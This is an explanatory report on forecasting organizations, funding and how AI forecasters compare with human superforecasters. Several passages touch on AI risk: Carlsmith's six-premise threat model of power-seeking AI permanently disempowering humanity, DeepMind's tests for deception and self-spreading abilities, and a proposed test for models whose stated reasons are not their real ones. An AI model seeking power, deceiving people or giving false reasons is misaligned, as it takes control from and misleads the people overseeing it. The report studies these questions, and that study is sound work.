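In 2023 Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review a report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Open Philanthropy funded the review with a $231,000 contract. Carlsmith had broken the risk into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying his probabilities gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

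The superforecasters filled in nearly the same survey as the report's earlier reviewers. Good Judgment published their combined forecasts, individual forecasts and written reviews.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build and afford advanced AI that makes plans and understands strategy | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
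| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than flawed AI that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of the flawed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises together a 42% chance, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they gave the last three together about 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They agreed with him that people would probably build such systems and have trouble making them safe, but disagreed about what the systems would do. Superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had disagreed over much the same question.

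Multiplying the superforecasters' figures for the six premises gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall forecast. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose there are two premises. One person gives them 10% and 50%, another gives them 50% and 10%, and a third gives them 10% each. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. But the three people's individual products are 5%, 5% and 1%, with a median of 5%.

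The survey also covered a possible flaw in the method, the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone judging the fifth premise should assume the first four have already come true, but can easily forget how strange and dangerous that world would be. Small underestimates then multiply. If six probabilities are each four-fifths of what they should be, their product is about a quarter of the correct value.

In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply about a 2.4% chance of both, which is higher than the 1% in the main exercise but covers 130 more years.

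Carlsmith changed his mind only somewhat, because the written arguments had not moved him much and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. The breakdown by premise is probably more useful than the 1% total, because a funder can see from it that research on the first three premises would do little to settle the disagreement.

### The Swift Centre's work for AI companies and officials

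For a 2024 paper on testing its Gemini models for dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind had Swift Centre forecasters predict when AI would reach high scores on the tests. The tests covered skills such as deceiving people, hacking, and spreading to other computers. Forecasts like these can be clearly checked against test results, and they can help a company judge how long it has to prepare safeguards. They don't predict whether anyone will be harmed, which also depends on who uses the model and how well others defend themselves.

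The Swift Centre describes its later work only in outline. In a reply to the forum post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a senior member of the centre wrote that it had helped leading AI companies with decisions and was advising a UK minister's team on a central policy. The same person was about to start a secondment advising an influential decision-making committee. The centre earns most of its income from such projects and thinks funders have neglected them. It would not give details of its work for AI companies, but hinted that some involved testing models for dangerous behavior. An outsider can't tell from this whether the forecasts were accurate or changed any decision.

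The centre has been more open about how it thinks a forecast should reach an official. It ran a public competition in which its own forecasters supplied probabilities and reasons on five subjects:

- how independently leading AI systems can act;
- job losses in British finance and IT;
- a possible AI market bubble;
- decisions by G20 countries on autonomous weapons;
- biological threats made easier by language models.

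The Swift Centre asked each entrant to choose one forecast and write a short brief for a British secretary of state. The brief had to set out up to three options, with their costs and risks, and recommend one. Doing nothing could be an option. According to the Swift Centre, an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, so a survey of technical risks is little use.

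People did both the forecasting and the advising in the competition, but it didn't test whether they were needed for either. An AI program could have supplied the five probabilities, and a chatbot could have drafted the options. The Swift Centre's stronger point is that somebody has to connect a probability to what a particular minister has the power to do.

### INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

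RAND's platform began as Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A research laboratory at the University of Maryland then ran it as INFER, the site where Samotsvety's founders formed their team. RAND took it on in February 2024 with Cultivate Labs, the company that built the software, and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024).

AI was one subject among many. One group of questions on the RAND platform was about which countries would lead in AI research, microelectronics and software, and in training and keeping skilled workers. An earlier question was whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public in 2023. OpenAI did not release it that year. RAND researchers also asked the crowd about China's ability to make advanced lithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto chips. They compared the answers with forecasts from RAND's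 own analysts and planned to use the results in proposals for US policy on AI.

In its review of the year, RAND (2024) counted 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions. Topics included Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 elections, African security and conflict in Syria. Each month, RAND assigned topics to 50 top performers, whom it called Pro Forecasters (unrelated to Metaculus's Pro Forecasters). It reports that they consistently beat the rest of the crowd. It also hired six of them to work directly with RAND analysts and teach the analysts to forecast.

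In May 2025, RAND still wanted the initiative to become the world's leading crowd forecasting program on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The program has since ended, and RAND keeps a read-only archive of it. The archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions over seven seasons, including those under the platform's earlier hosts. People wrote roughly nine explanations for every ten forecasts.

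This is a clear case of human forecasting work ending, but the archive gives no date or reason. Volunteers don't seem to have been leaving in 2024. The platform averaged about 28,700 forecasts a season over its life, so if a season lasted about a year, 2024 was slightly busier than normal. Nothing in RAND's account suggests that software replaced the volunteers. AI developers also lose a source of questions, because ForecastBench had drawn some of its market questions from the platform.

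### Whether people with AI help forecast better

"Superforecasters plus AI" could be more accurate than superforecasters alone, or more accurate than AI alone. A client who can buy the AI forecast for a few dollars cares mainly about the second comparison.

The 991-participant trial that Metaculus cites (Schoenegger et al., 2024) is evidence for the first. Participants answered six forecasting questions and could consult a chatbot. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that wouldn't give probabilities. Both GPT-4 Turbo groups were between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group.

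Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. Without one question that produced extreme results, the improvements were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one, but the quality of the advice still explains only part of the benefit. Participants may have gained from looking up facts or simply from talking through a question. They may also have copied the chatbot's number, which could have been better than their own even when the chatbot reasoned badly.

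The trial used a 2023 model and ordinary participants, so it's weak evidence about a superforecaster working with a 2026 system. It also wasn't designed to show whether people improved on what the chatbot would have forecast alone. The evidence on skilled forecasters is mostly their own impressions, such as those of the Metaculus professionals who credited their improvement more to teamwork than to AI.

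Adding people's forecasts to an AI's can reduce error even when the people are less accurate. Suppose the AI's forecasts have an average squared error of 1, in arbitrary units, relative to the true probability, and the people's have 2. If their mistakes are uncorrelated, the best weighted average puts two-thirds of the weight on the AI and has a squared error of 0.67, a third less than the AI alone. The benefit shrinks as their mistakes become more alike, and disappears once the correlation reaches about 0.71.

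Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster was less accurate than traders' prices, but combining its forecasts with those prices gave better accuracy than the prices alone. People who have fallen behind AI could improve its forecasts in the same way. But forecasters who do their research with the same language models that power the bots are likely to pick up the same mistakes, so a client may gain less from having both human and AI forecasts as superforecasters rely more on AI.

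### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

A conditional question is about how likely one event is if another happens. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2025, put such questions to 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The specialists' median estimate was a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. It rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

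These questions are hard to score. A forecast can't be scored if its condition never comes true, so a test with conditions that each have a 10% chance would need about 1,000 questions to get 100 scores. Even when the condition does come true, the event may be too rare to show whether the forecast was accurate. At 1.5% a year, an epidemic of that kind would happen about once in 67 years.

A conditional forecast can be misleading about what difference an action would make. Central banks tend to make emergency interest rate cuts when the economy is already in trouble, so a forecaster could correctly give a higher chance of recession if the bank makes such a cut than if it doesn't, even though the cut itself makes a recession less likely. The biological forecasts may have a milder form of this problem. In a world where language models match top virologists, other laboratory tools have probably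 improved too, so some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% might have little to do with language models.

In a reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive argued that decision-makers often find conditional policy forecasts the most helpful kind, such as forecasts of how much various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Prediction markets have no good way to collect such forecasts, so the institute pays people for them.

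People may still have an edge over AI on these questions, but nobody has published a clear measurement of its size. The institute found that AI did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, but that result covers only AI, and people may find conditional questions harder too. The claim that top superforecasters are still ahead is so far based only on the judgment of the institute's experts.

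Randomized experiments are a promising way to get such a measurement because they provide answers to causal questions. Before a trial of cash payments to poor families, for instance, people and programs could both forecast how much the payments will raise school attendance. The Social Science Prediction Platform already collects forecasts of research results. An economist who works with its data wrote in the same forum discussion that researchers could use such forecasts to decide how many participants a study needs.

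Some political scientists have begun to publish human and AI forecasts together. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares surveyed experts' forecasts of political events with those of Mantic, FutureSearch and Preseen. Some questions have a second and third step, each with several possible outcomes, which is closer to how a decision-maker thinks than a single yes/no question. The comparison isn't fair yet, however. The experts answered only six of the main questions, too few to show who is better. Mantic's program made its forecasts on 16 June, six weeks before the expert survey closed, and Bright Line Watch adjusts one version of the expert forecasts for pessimism.

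Long-range questions are hard to learn from. FutureSearch's program gave its low forecast for halving US respiratory infections by 2040 because a long chain of requirements would all have to be met. More than 200 viruses cause colds, 50 years of vaccine research had failed, and the developer of one proposed solution was at least five to seven years from selling it. This reasoning, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, sounds careful but has the same structure as Carlsmith's six premises, so small underestimates can multiply in the same way.

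Nobody can check that forecast before 2040, or the superforecasters' 1% forecast before 2070. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed that a good short-term record doesn't settle whose long-range forecasts to trust. AI companies are already making long-range forecasts despite this uncertainty. Preseen's program, for example, has forecast whether the NASDAQ will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030.

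### Writing the questions and answering to clients

Hatch complains that no leaderboard measures the quality of the questions, which he considers half the work in areas such as geopolitics and strategic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has some evidence that writing good questions matters. It interviewed experts to find events that would change their minds about AI risk, and turned these into forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would shift their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. The average interview-based question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025).

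The study had only eight participants, who were predicting their own changes of mind. It also compared careful questions with popular ones, so it doesn't show whether people write better questions than software does. Metaculus already lets software write the questions for its two-week contests, and Good Judgment's plan to build a question-generation tool suggests that it doesn't expect question writing to remain a purely human skill either.

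Another defense of human forecasting is that organizations benefit from doing it themselves. A researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone the researcher spoke to saw accurate forecasts as something like a side effect, and valued the process more because it made colleagues agree on a question, expose their disagreements and break down their reasoning. If they are right, an organization that just buys forecasts from a program misses most of the benefit. But these were the opinions of people interested in forecasting, and there are no results yet from the planned experiments on whether forecasts improve institutions' decisions.

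Human forecasting teams are accountable to their clients, who can question them about their reasons and go elsewhere if their record is poor. Good Judgment tracks its forecasters' accuracy and takes its topics from decision-makers, and RAND placed forecasters beside its analysts. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says policymakers like to rely on recognized experts, whose views they can cite in a government report. This may keep people employed even where they are no more accurate than AI. But this accountability doesn't extend to the public. The institute says it has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, but like the Swift Centre, it can't share most of the details.

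A program can also answer a client's questions faster. The forecaster behind Telling the Future, who works with Preseen, thinks a probability alone was always of limited use to decision-makers. They also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so, and to explore many alternatives. Assembling human forecasters for each alternative is often too slow and expensive. The $231,000 Open Philanthropy committed to the Carlsmith review would buy nearly 29,000 forecasts at $8 each, the price of an answer about respiratory infections from FutureSearch's program. A client could spend a small part of that sum on follow-up questions and still save most of it.

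The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, whose organization pays people for forecasts, expects much the same change. He thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and let officials include confidential documents they could not show to a crowd. He also thinks AI will be able to produce the huge numbers of conditional forecasts needed to find out what people really disagree about, which is tedious work for people. He expects tools and tests for AI forecasts to become a much larger part of the institute's work.

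## QURI and Sage: makers of estimation tools that turned to AI

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) and Sage are small nonprofits that make software for people who forecast and estimate. QURI began using language models to help its existing audience of researchers build and check their estimates. Sage kept its forecasting tools running but put more effort into a new subject, the abilities of AI, and a new audience of policymakers and the general public.

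### Calculating with ranges

Ozzie Gooen started QURI in 2019 to build software that helps researchers reason about uncertain questions. Nuño Sempere, one of Samotsvety's founders, was on its small staff for a few years. QURI's best-known tools are Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges as well as single numbers, and Squiggle, a simple programming language for the same kind of estimate.

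Suppose an estimator is 90% sure that a job will take 5 to 20 hours and 90% sure that each hour will cost $50 to $200. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a total of $250 to $4,000. That range is too wide for 90% confidence, because a job that takes unusually long will rarely also have an unusually high hourly rate.

To get the right range, the estimator first has to choose a shape for the uncertainty. A common choice for quantities that can't be negative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The median is then the geometric mean of the two ends, which is 10 hours and $100 an hour, so the median total is $1,000. Each logarithm has a standard deviation of

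ln(20 / 5) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.421.

If hours and rates are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 0.421 × √2 ≈ 0.596 on the same scale. The 90% range is therefore $1,000 × e^(±1.645 × 0.596), or about $375 to $2,665. The range of $250 to $4,000 would contain the true cost 98% of the time.

Independence matters because if the longest jobs always had the highest rates, the wide range would be the correct 90% range. For more complicated formulas, the software can draw a random value from each range, do the calculation and repeat this thousands of times.

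Squiggle starts from Guesstimate's syntax, according to *Announcing Squiggle Hub*, which introduced a site for sharing Squiggle models. A reader of *Squiggle Early Access* asked whether the language was for people whose models were too complicated for Guesstimate but who didn't want to write much code. Gooen (2025) wrote in *Introducing Squiggle AI* that highly skilled experts often struggled with the basic programming Squiggle required and made mistakes in their models.

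### Gooen's case for AI

Gooen had already argued in June 2024, in *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting*, that improvements relying heavily on AI had more potential than traditional innovations in forecasting. He thought language models could do almost every step, including writing questions, gathering data, interviewing experts, forecasting and presenting the results, though not necessarily cheaply or well. He was considering what this meant for QURI's plans and suggested that similar organizations do the same.

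One of his reasons was that programs are easier to study than people. Researchers can run the same model hundreds of times, change one thing and see what happens. They can also partly backtest a model on past events, which they can't do with people who remember the outcomes.

Gooen expected bots to gradually dominate open platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, and warned that this might scare off human forecasters and leave the platforms feeling like "ghost towns". The Metaculus Cup's entry figures showed no clear sign of this up to spring 2026.

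A reader doubted that AI could come up with the options a decision-maker should consider. The reader imagined a foreign government that had refused for 20 years to sign an agreement with the US. A forecaster might reasonably give it a 10% chance of signing within a year, until a new ambassador thought of lobbying every member of parliament individually. Gooen accepted that AI might take a while to match some kinds of human invention, but thought it could automate much routine strategic work, such as some of what hedge fund researchers do. The reader proposed having forecasters judge a mixture of options from people and AI. This would be a useful test, though it would only show which options forecasters thought were best, and they could be wrong about which would work.

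Gooen also warned that if language models improved much faster than the software around them, the only useful work might be at the large AI companies, leaving none for small nonprofits.

### Squiggle AI

QURI released Squiggle AI in January 2025. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether it is worth opening a bubble tea shop in Berkeley, and gets a working Squiggle model, usually 100 to 200 lines long. At launch the program used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

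Language models contain little information about Squiggle, so the program first gives Claude about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) about the language. Claude drafts the code, including some tests, and the program runs it. If the code fails, Claude keeps trying to repair it until it runs. The user can then have Claude look for suspicious results and revise the estimates, or improve the explanations, as many times as they like. The whole process usually took 20 seconds to three minutes and cost 10 to 35 cents.

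These repairs ensure that the model runs, but its assumptions may still be unreasonable. How much a bad assumption matters depends on the question. In one example, Squiggle AI estimated that giving $1 billion to the Against Malaria Foundation would produce 8 million years of healthy life, while spending it on restoring Notre-Dame would produce 9,000. Because the first estimate is almost 900 times the second, even a tenfold error in either would leave the ranking unchanged. But for the bubble tea shop, a modest error in rent or sales could turn an expected loss into a profit.

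Gooen warned that the program was often highly overconfident and left out important considerations. In the earlier example, if Claude gave 7 to 14 hours and $70 to $140 an hour when the wider ranges were justified, the 90% range for the total would shrink to about $600 to $1,600. That range would contain the true cost only about 59% of the time, even though Squiggle had calculated it correctly from Claude's inputs. Gooen advised users to change the assumptions to fit their own views and to generate several models for each question, because different runs often reached very different results.

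QURI didn't measure the quality of Squiggle AI's estimates, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most projects and formal tests would have been complicated and expensive. The evidence is mostly Gooen's experience and users' reactions. He said building a model now took him 10 to 30 minutes instead of two to three hours. About 20 people came to QURI's three workshops, and participants strongly preferred Squiggle AI to writing the code themselves.

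In the months before the launch post, only 30 people outside QURI ran the program, 168 times in total. Even at 35 cents a run, that would have cost less than $60.

Another reader questioned why QURI needed its own language, since Python is much more widely used and already has tools for this kind of model. Gooen replied that Squiggle's interface was well suited to estimation and that Squiggle AI could be adapted to produce Python. The question became more important once AI was writing the code, because being easy for beginners to write is less of an advantage when they no longer write the code themselves, though they still need to read the model to check its assumptions.

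### RoastMyPost

QURI's next AI tool checks essays and research documents. Gooen (2025), in *Announcing RoastMyPost*, explained that the program splits a document into chunks and runs separate checks on each one, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main checks at its release in December 2025 were these:

| Check | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Searches the web, then judges the claim | Often misses context, and can be expensive |
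| Fallacies | Looks for errors from a list of types | Too critical, and doesn't search the web |
| Forecasts | Makes its own forecast and flags large differences | Covers only yes/no forecasts given as percentages |
| Arithmetic | Recalculates with ordinary software where possible | Limited mainly to simple sums |
| Links | Tests whether the linked page exists | Doesn't test whether the page is relevant |

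Gooen said the program raised a significant number of false alarms, so people should use it to find passages worth another look rather than to decide whether a document is reliable. One user, commenting under *Announcing RoastMyPost* on the forum LessWrong, said the program found two real problems in a post but also repeatedly flagged unjustified leaps in the introduction, probably because it hadn't read the second half, where the justifications were.

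Another user found that most of the flags they opened were misunderstandings. The fact check contained the false claim that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimp, an error Gooen thought might come from confusing the number killed with the number alive at one time. A third user, who tested the tool on philosophical writing, said it had flagged a claim for lacking empirical support when the claim was that something else lacked empirical support. That user still found the tool somewhat helpful for predicting how readers might misunderstand a draft.

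False alarms are a serious problem because most statements in a careful document are true. If a post makes 50 factual claims and two are wrong, a checker that catches both errors but also flags 10% of the true claims will produce about seven flags, only two of them useful. Running more searches for each claim would probably help, but it would cost more. QURI tried letting AI agents decide for themselves how to check a document, and found that this was much slower and more expensive, with little improvement.

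### Why QURI stopped developing new tools

On 19 June 2026, six months after releasing RoastMyPost, Gooen (2026) announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that QURI would stop developing software and doing research. It would keep Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost online, with security updates but no major changes. It would formally close two older projects, Foretold and Metaforecast, which had not worked for some time.

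The change left QURI with no full-time employees. Gooen remained president of the board, a few part-time contractors stayed on, and QURI had enough money to maintain the software for at least four years. Gooen said researchers were still using Guesstimate and Squiggle.

He gave three reasons. QURI's computing budget had become a particular constraint, he was more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon, and Google DeepMind had offered him a job in AI safety. He expected to do more good there and planned to start the following week. He thought it possible but unlikely that he would return to QURI full-time.

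AI was therefore central to the decision, but Gooen didn't say that it had replaced QURI's work or made its tools obsolete. By then, QURI's own work also involved a good deal of AI. Of the 20 posts that Gooen published on the Effective Altruism Forum from June 2024 to the announcement, at least 11 mentioned AI or language models in the title. Foresight Institute's page *Ozzie Gooen* lists a 2026 grant to him for using language models to evaluate strategy documents. Ending development at QURI reduced work on both AI tools and tools for human estimators.

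Replying to comments on the announcement, Gooen said it had been hard to raise money, even though QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million. Most effective altruist funders were focusing on fields such as technical AI safety and biological risks, and Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund had closed. He didn't list fundraising among his reasons for leaving, but more money would have eased the shortage of computing.

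When someone asked why QURI hadn't become a company, Gooen said the market was small and that selling to businesses would have distracted him from the altruistic researchers he wanted to help. He was also unsure that Squiggle offered enough to a large company now that language models were so much more powerful. Here he came closer to saying that AI had weakened the case for QURI's tools, but he was explaining why he hadn't started a business, not why he was leaving.

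### Sage's move from calibration to AI

Like QURI, Sage has links to Samotsvety, through its founder, Eli Lifland, and a founding advisor, Misha Yagudin. Its early tools helped people become better forecasters. Fatebook lets users record predictions and see how they turned out, and *Sage Future* describes Quantified Intuitions as a way to practice assigning probabilities with quick feedback.

Sage also applied this idea to flashcards. Sage Future told a LessWrong user that the program picks a percentage at random each time, such as 50% or 90%, and asks for a range that the user is that sure contains the answer. A user whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 60% of the time learns to make them wider.

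In October 2023 Sage launched AI Digest, a website that uses charts and interactive demonstrations to explain what AI can do. According to AI Digest, the project exists because policymakers and the public need to be well informed about AI but can hardly keep up with it, and because reading papers is no substitute for seeing what AI does.

AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, a funding appeal from mid-2025, describes a more ambitious aim. The team wanted to become a trusted source during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. It hoped to influence governments mainly by informing educated people interested in AI, as well as journalists and experts. This was a much broader audience than the "impactful communities" that Sage's LessWrong profile had described as its users.

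The AI Village, an AI Digest project, puts AI agents from different companies in a shared environment and gives them goals to pursue on computers. The team ran it as a live demonstration, but one donor, Joel Becker, thought it was more valuable as science because it could reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. He said it was hard to draw lessons from it so far, because there were very few trials and he wasn't sure how well the team had set up the agents.

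AI Digest had about 15,000 newsletter subscribers by June 2025. The British civil service used two of its explainers in training on advanced AI. This shows that the work reached officials, but not that it changed any decisions. The team admitted the effects were hard to measure and planned to collect examples of people using its work.

### The yearly AI survey

Sage continued to collect human forecasts through AI Digest, but now about AI. A $7,275 contract, recorded in Good Ventures' *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions*, supported writing questions for its first yearly survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's answers with what had happened by the end of 2025.

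| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
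| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, but some of the starting values make the progress people had to predict look larger than it was. OpenAI announced results for its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 413 forecasters on the leaderboard, of whom 275 answered after that announcement. For those 275, forecasting 40% meant predicting a rise of 16 points rather than 38.

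The error on revenue was much larger. The starting value was out of date, and Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the right starting value, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

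The respondents were not typical of AI researchers or the public. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even this group underestimated the growth in revenue. The survey is more useful for checking one community's expectations than for learning what forecasters in general believed.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and added questions about how much AI speeds up work. Participants submitted their forecasts by 25 January.

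### Two kinds of change

QURI's AI tools did part of the work of building an estimate. Someone who used Squiggle AI still chose the question and judged the assumptions, but no longer had to write most of the model. In Sage's survey, people still made the forecasts, but the questions were about AI. Sage's director, Adam Binks, also led its work on forecasting and reasoning tools until about January 2025, and then planned to spend three-quarters of his time on AI Digest. Sage still maintained Fatebook in mid-2025, and a separate team was exploring AI tools to improve people's reasoning, an approach much closer to QURI's.

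Funding doesn't seem to have prompted Sage's move toward AI, since AI Digest was already running when Open Philanthropy gave it $550,000 in 2024. The funder also gave Sage's forecasting tools the same amount that year. Open Philanthropy's *Sage software tools for forecasting* lists that grant under its forecasting program, while *Sage AI explainers* lists the AI Digest grant under its program on risks from advanced AI.

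AI Digest could also attract people who cared about AI but not particularly about forecasting tools. Daniel Kokotajlo gave $100,000 because he was excited about the AI Village, and Becker directed another $71,700 to the project. By mid-2025 the team had three people and wanted $800,000 to stay that size for a year, or $2.3 million to grow quickly. By then QURI depended mainly on Gooen, so when he took another job, nobody was left to carry on its research.

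## Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund, 2024 to 2026, and the dispute over its value

Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting fund in March 2026. The fund had started when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, and it had paid for work at Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute, Sage, Mantic, FutureSearch and the Swift Centre. Ozzie Gooen mentioned the closure when he explained why QURI had found it hard to raise money. The fund had asked for proposals on AI forecasting shortly before it closed, and Coefficient Giving went on making some forecasting grants through a fund for AI, so the closure does not necessarily mean that charitable funders had given up on human forecasting.

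### Two years as a separate program

Open Philanthropy had made forecasting grants since 2015. Its AI governance team was responsible for them until August 2023, when Benjamin Tereick was hired to lead the work. Javier Prieto then joined him from the AI governance team, and in early 2024 forecasting became a separate program with the two of them as its full-time staff.

Tereick wrote that they wanted more decision-makers to use forecasts, and more accurate forecasts on questions that could affect those people's decisions. They weren't sure which kind of project would do the most good, so they planned to fund several kinds. They were open to questions about global health as well as catastrophic risks. They also ran forecasting inside Open Philanthropy, where grantmakers often predict the results of the grants they approve.

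By November 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* listed 31 grants worth more than $44 million. More than half of this money seems to predate the separate program. The table adds up the awards with known dates. Most are taken from *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"* by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money. The 2025 total comes from a participant in a forum discussion.

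| Year | Awards | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | at least $8.3 million | The Maryland laboratory that ran INFER |
| 2022 | at least $6.3 million | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 2023 | at least $3.1 million | Metaculus |
| 2024 | at least $3.3 million | Metaculus |
| 2025 | $15.9 million | Forecasting Research Institute |

Open Philanthropy also lists an undated $5.5 million grant to Metaculus, apparently from before 2023, which the table leaves out. The separate program doesn't seem to have raised spending quickly. The jump in 2025 came mainly from one $10.08 million award to the Forecasting Research Institute. Awards often pay for more than one year of work, so the recipients' spending probably changed less from year to year than the awards did.

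### How much of the money went to AI

Open Philanthropy's forecasting program gave Mantic $610,000 to improve language models' forecasts and apply them to AI governance. It also gave FutureSearch $356,000 to automate the writing of forecasting questions, according to Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*.

Open Philanthropy's program on AI risk paid for other forecasting work. It gave $532,400 to Metaculus for tournaments between language models and people, and $100,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a test of language-model forecasters. The institute also received $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts and $358,850 to define and forecast "tripwire" tests, meant to show that an AI system has gained a dangerous ability.

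The next table groups these grants with the other forecasting awards that seem to date from 2024 or later.

| Purpose | Forecasting program | AI-risk program |
|---|---|---|
| Building or testing AI forecasters | $0.97 million | $0.63 million |
| Asking people about AI | – | $1.43 million |
| Platforms, tools and workshops for people | $3.53 million | – |
| General support for the Forecasting Research Institute | $10.08 million | – |
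| **Total** | **$14.58 million** | **$2.06 million** |

Grants clearly for AI forecasters or AI questions made up 18% of the total across both programs. Including general support for the Forecasting Research Institute raises AI's share to 79%. The true share is probably closer to 79%, since everything the institute announced on the Effective Altruism Forum in the second half of 2025 involved AI.

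Only about 10% of the total clearly went to building or testing AI forecasters, and the institute spends much of its effort on asking people about AI. The estimate has gaps because several grants have no date and the listed awards cover only about three-quarters of what the forecasting program seems to have given in 2024 and 2025.

### The last call for proposals

The fund's final plan, set out in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, offered about $8 million to $10 million for work on AI, roughly a fifth of everything the forecasting program had given until then. The forecasting team expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $1 million. If the team had spent the full amount, the share of the program's listed awards that was clearly for AI would have risen from 7% to between 40% and 45%.

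Half of the call was about AI for forecasting. The team wanted programs that could answer forecasting questions, and others that could help with tasks such as writing questions, building models or explaining a forecast to an official. It gave Squiggle AI as an example of a model-building tool.

The team said AI forecasters were close to matching the pooled forecasts of ordinary people and would soon match or beat top superforecasters, perhaps before 2030 even without special training. That prediction held up well, at least on one benchmark: in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had likely matched superforecasters. The team also expected AI to do a growing share of forecasting work because it would be cheaper, faster and easier to use. But it also invited projects in which AI would help human forecasters, and it counted experience as a forecaster in an applicant's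 favor.

The team wanted forecasts to be useful for making decisions as well as accurate. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no clear reason to do anything differently. The team thought conditional forecasts, such as how far a particular carbon tax would cut emissions, would often be more useful. It was also interested in tools that break a vague question, such as what a policy's overall effect will be, into parts that forecasters can answer.

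The other half of the call was about "sound reasoning". The team thought AI companies would fix glaring errors, such as invented court cases, because customers would object to them. Subtler faults might remain if they didn't hurt sales, and companies could even have a reason to keep some, such as flattery, which many users like. The team wanted tools such as fact-checkers, and tests of whether models reason honestly. In one proposed test, researchers ask a model to justify an answer, then change the factor it gave as its reason. If the answer stays the same, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

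The team had considered whether this work might speed up the development of dangerous AI. It judged the risk acceptable because the sums were modest and the projects would mostly apply existing models.

### The closure

Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund. It would still review the proposals but expected to support fewer projects than it had planned. The fund stopped operating on 30 March.

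Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice posted by a University of Washington research center on 19 March, also lists forecasting among the topics on which the funder would pay for courses, fellowships and conferences.

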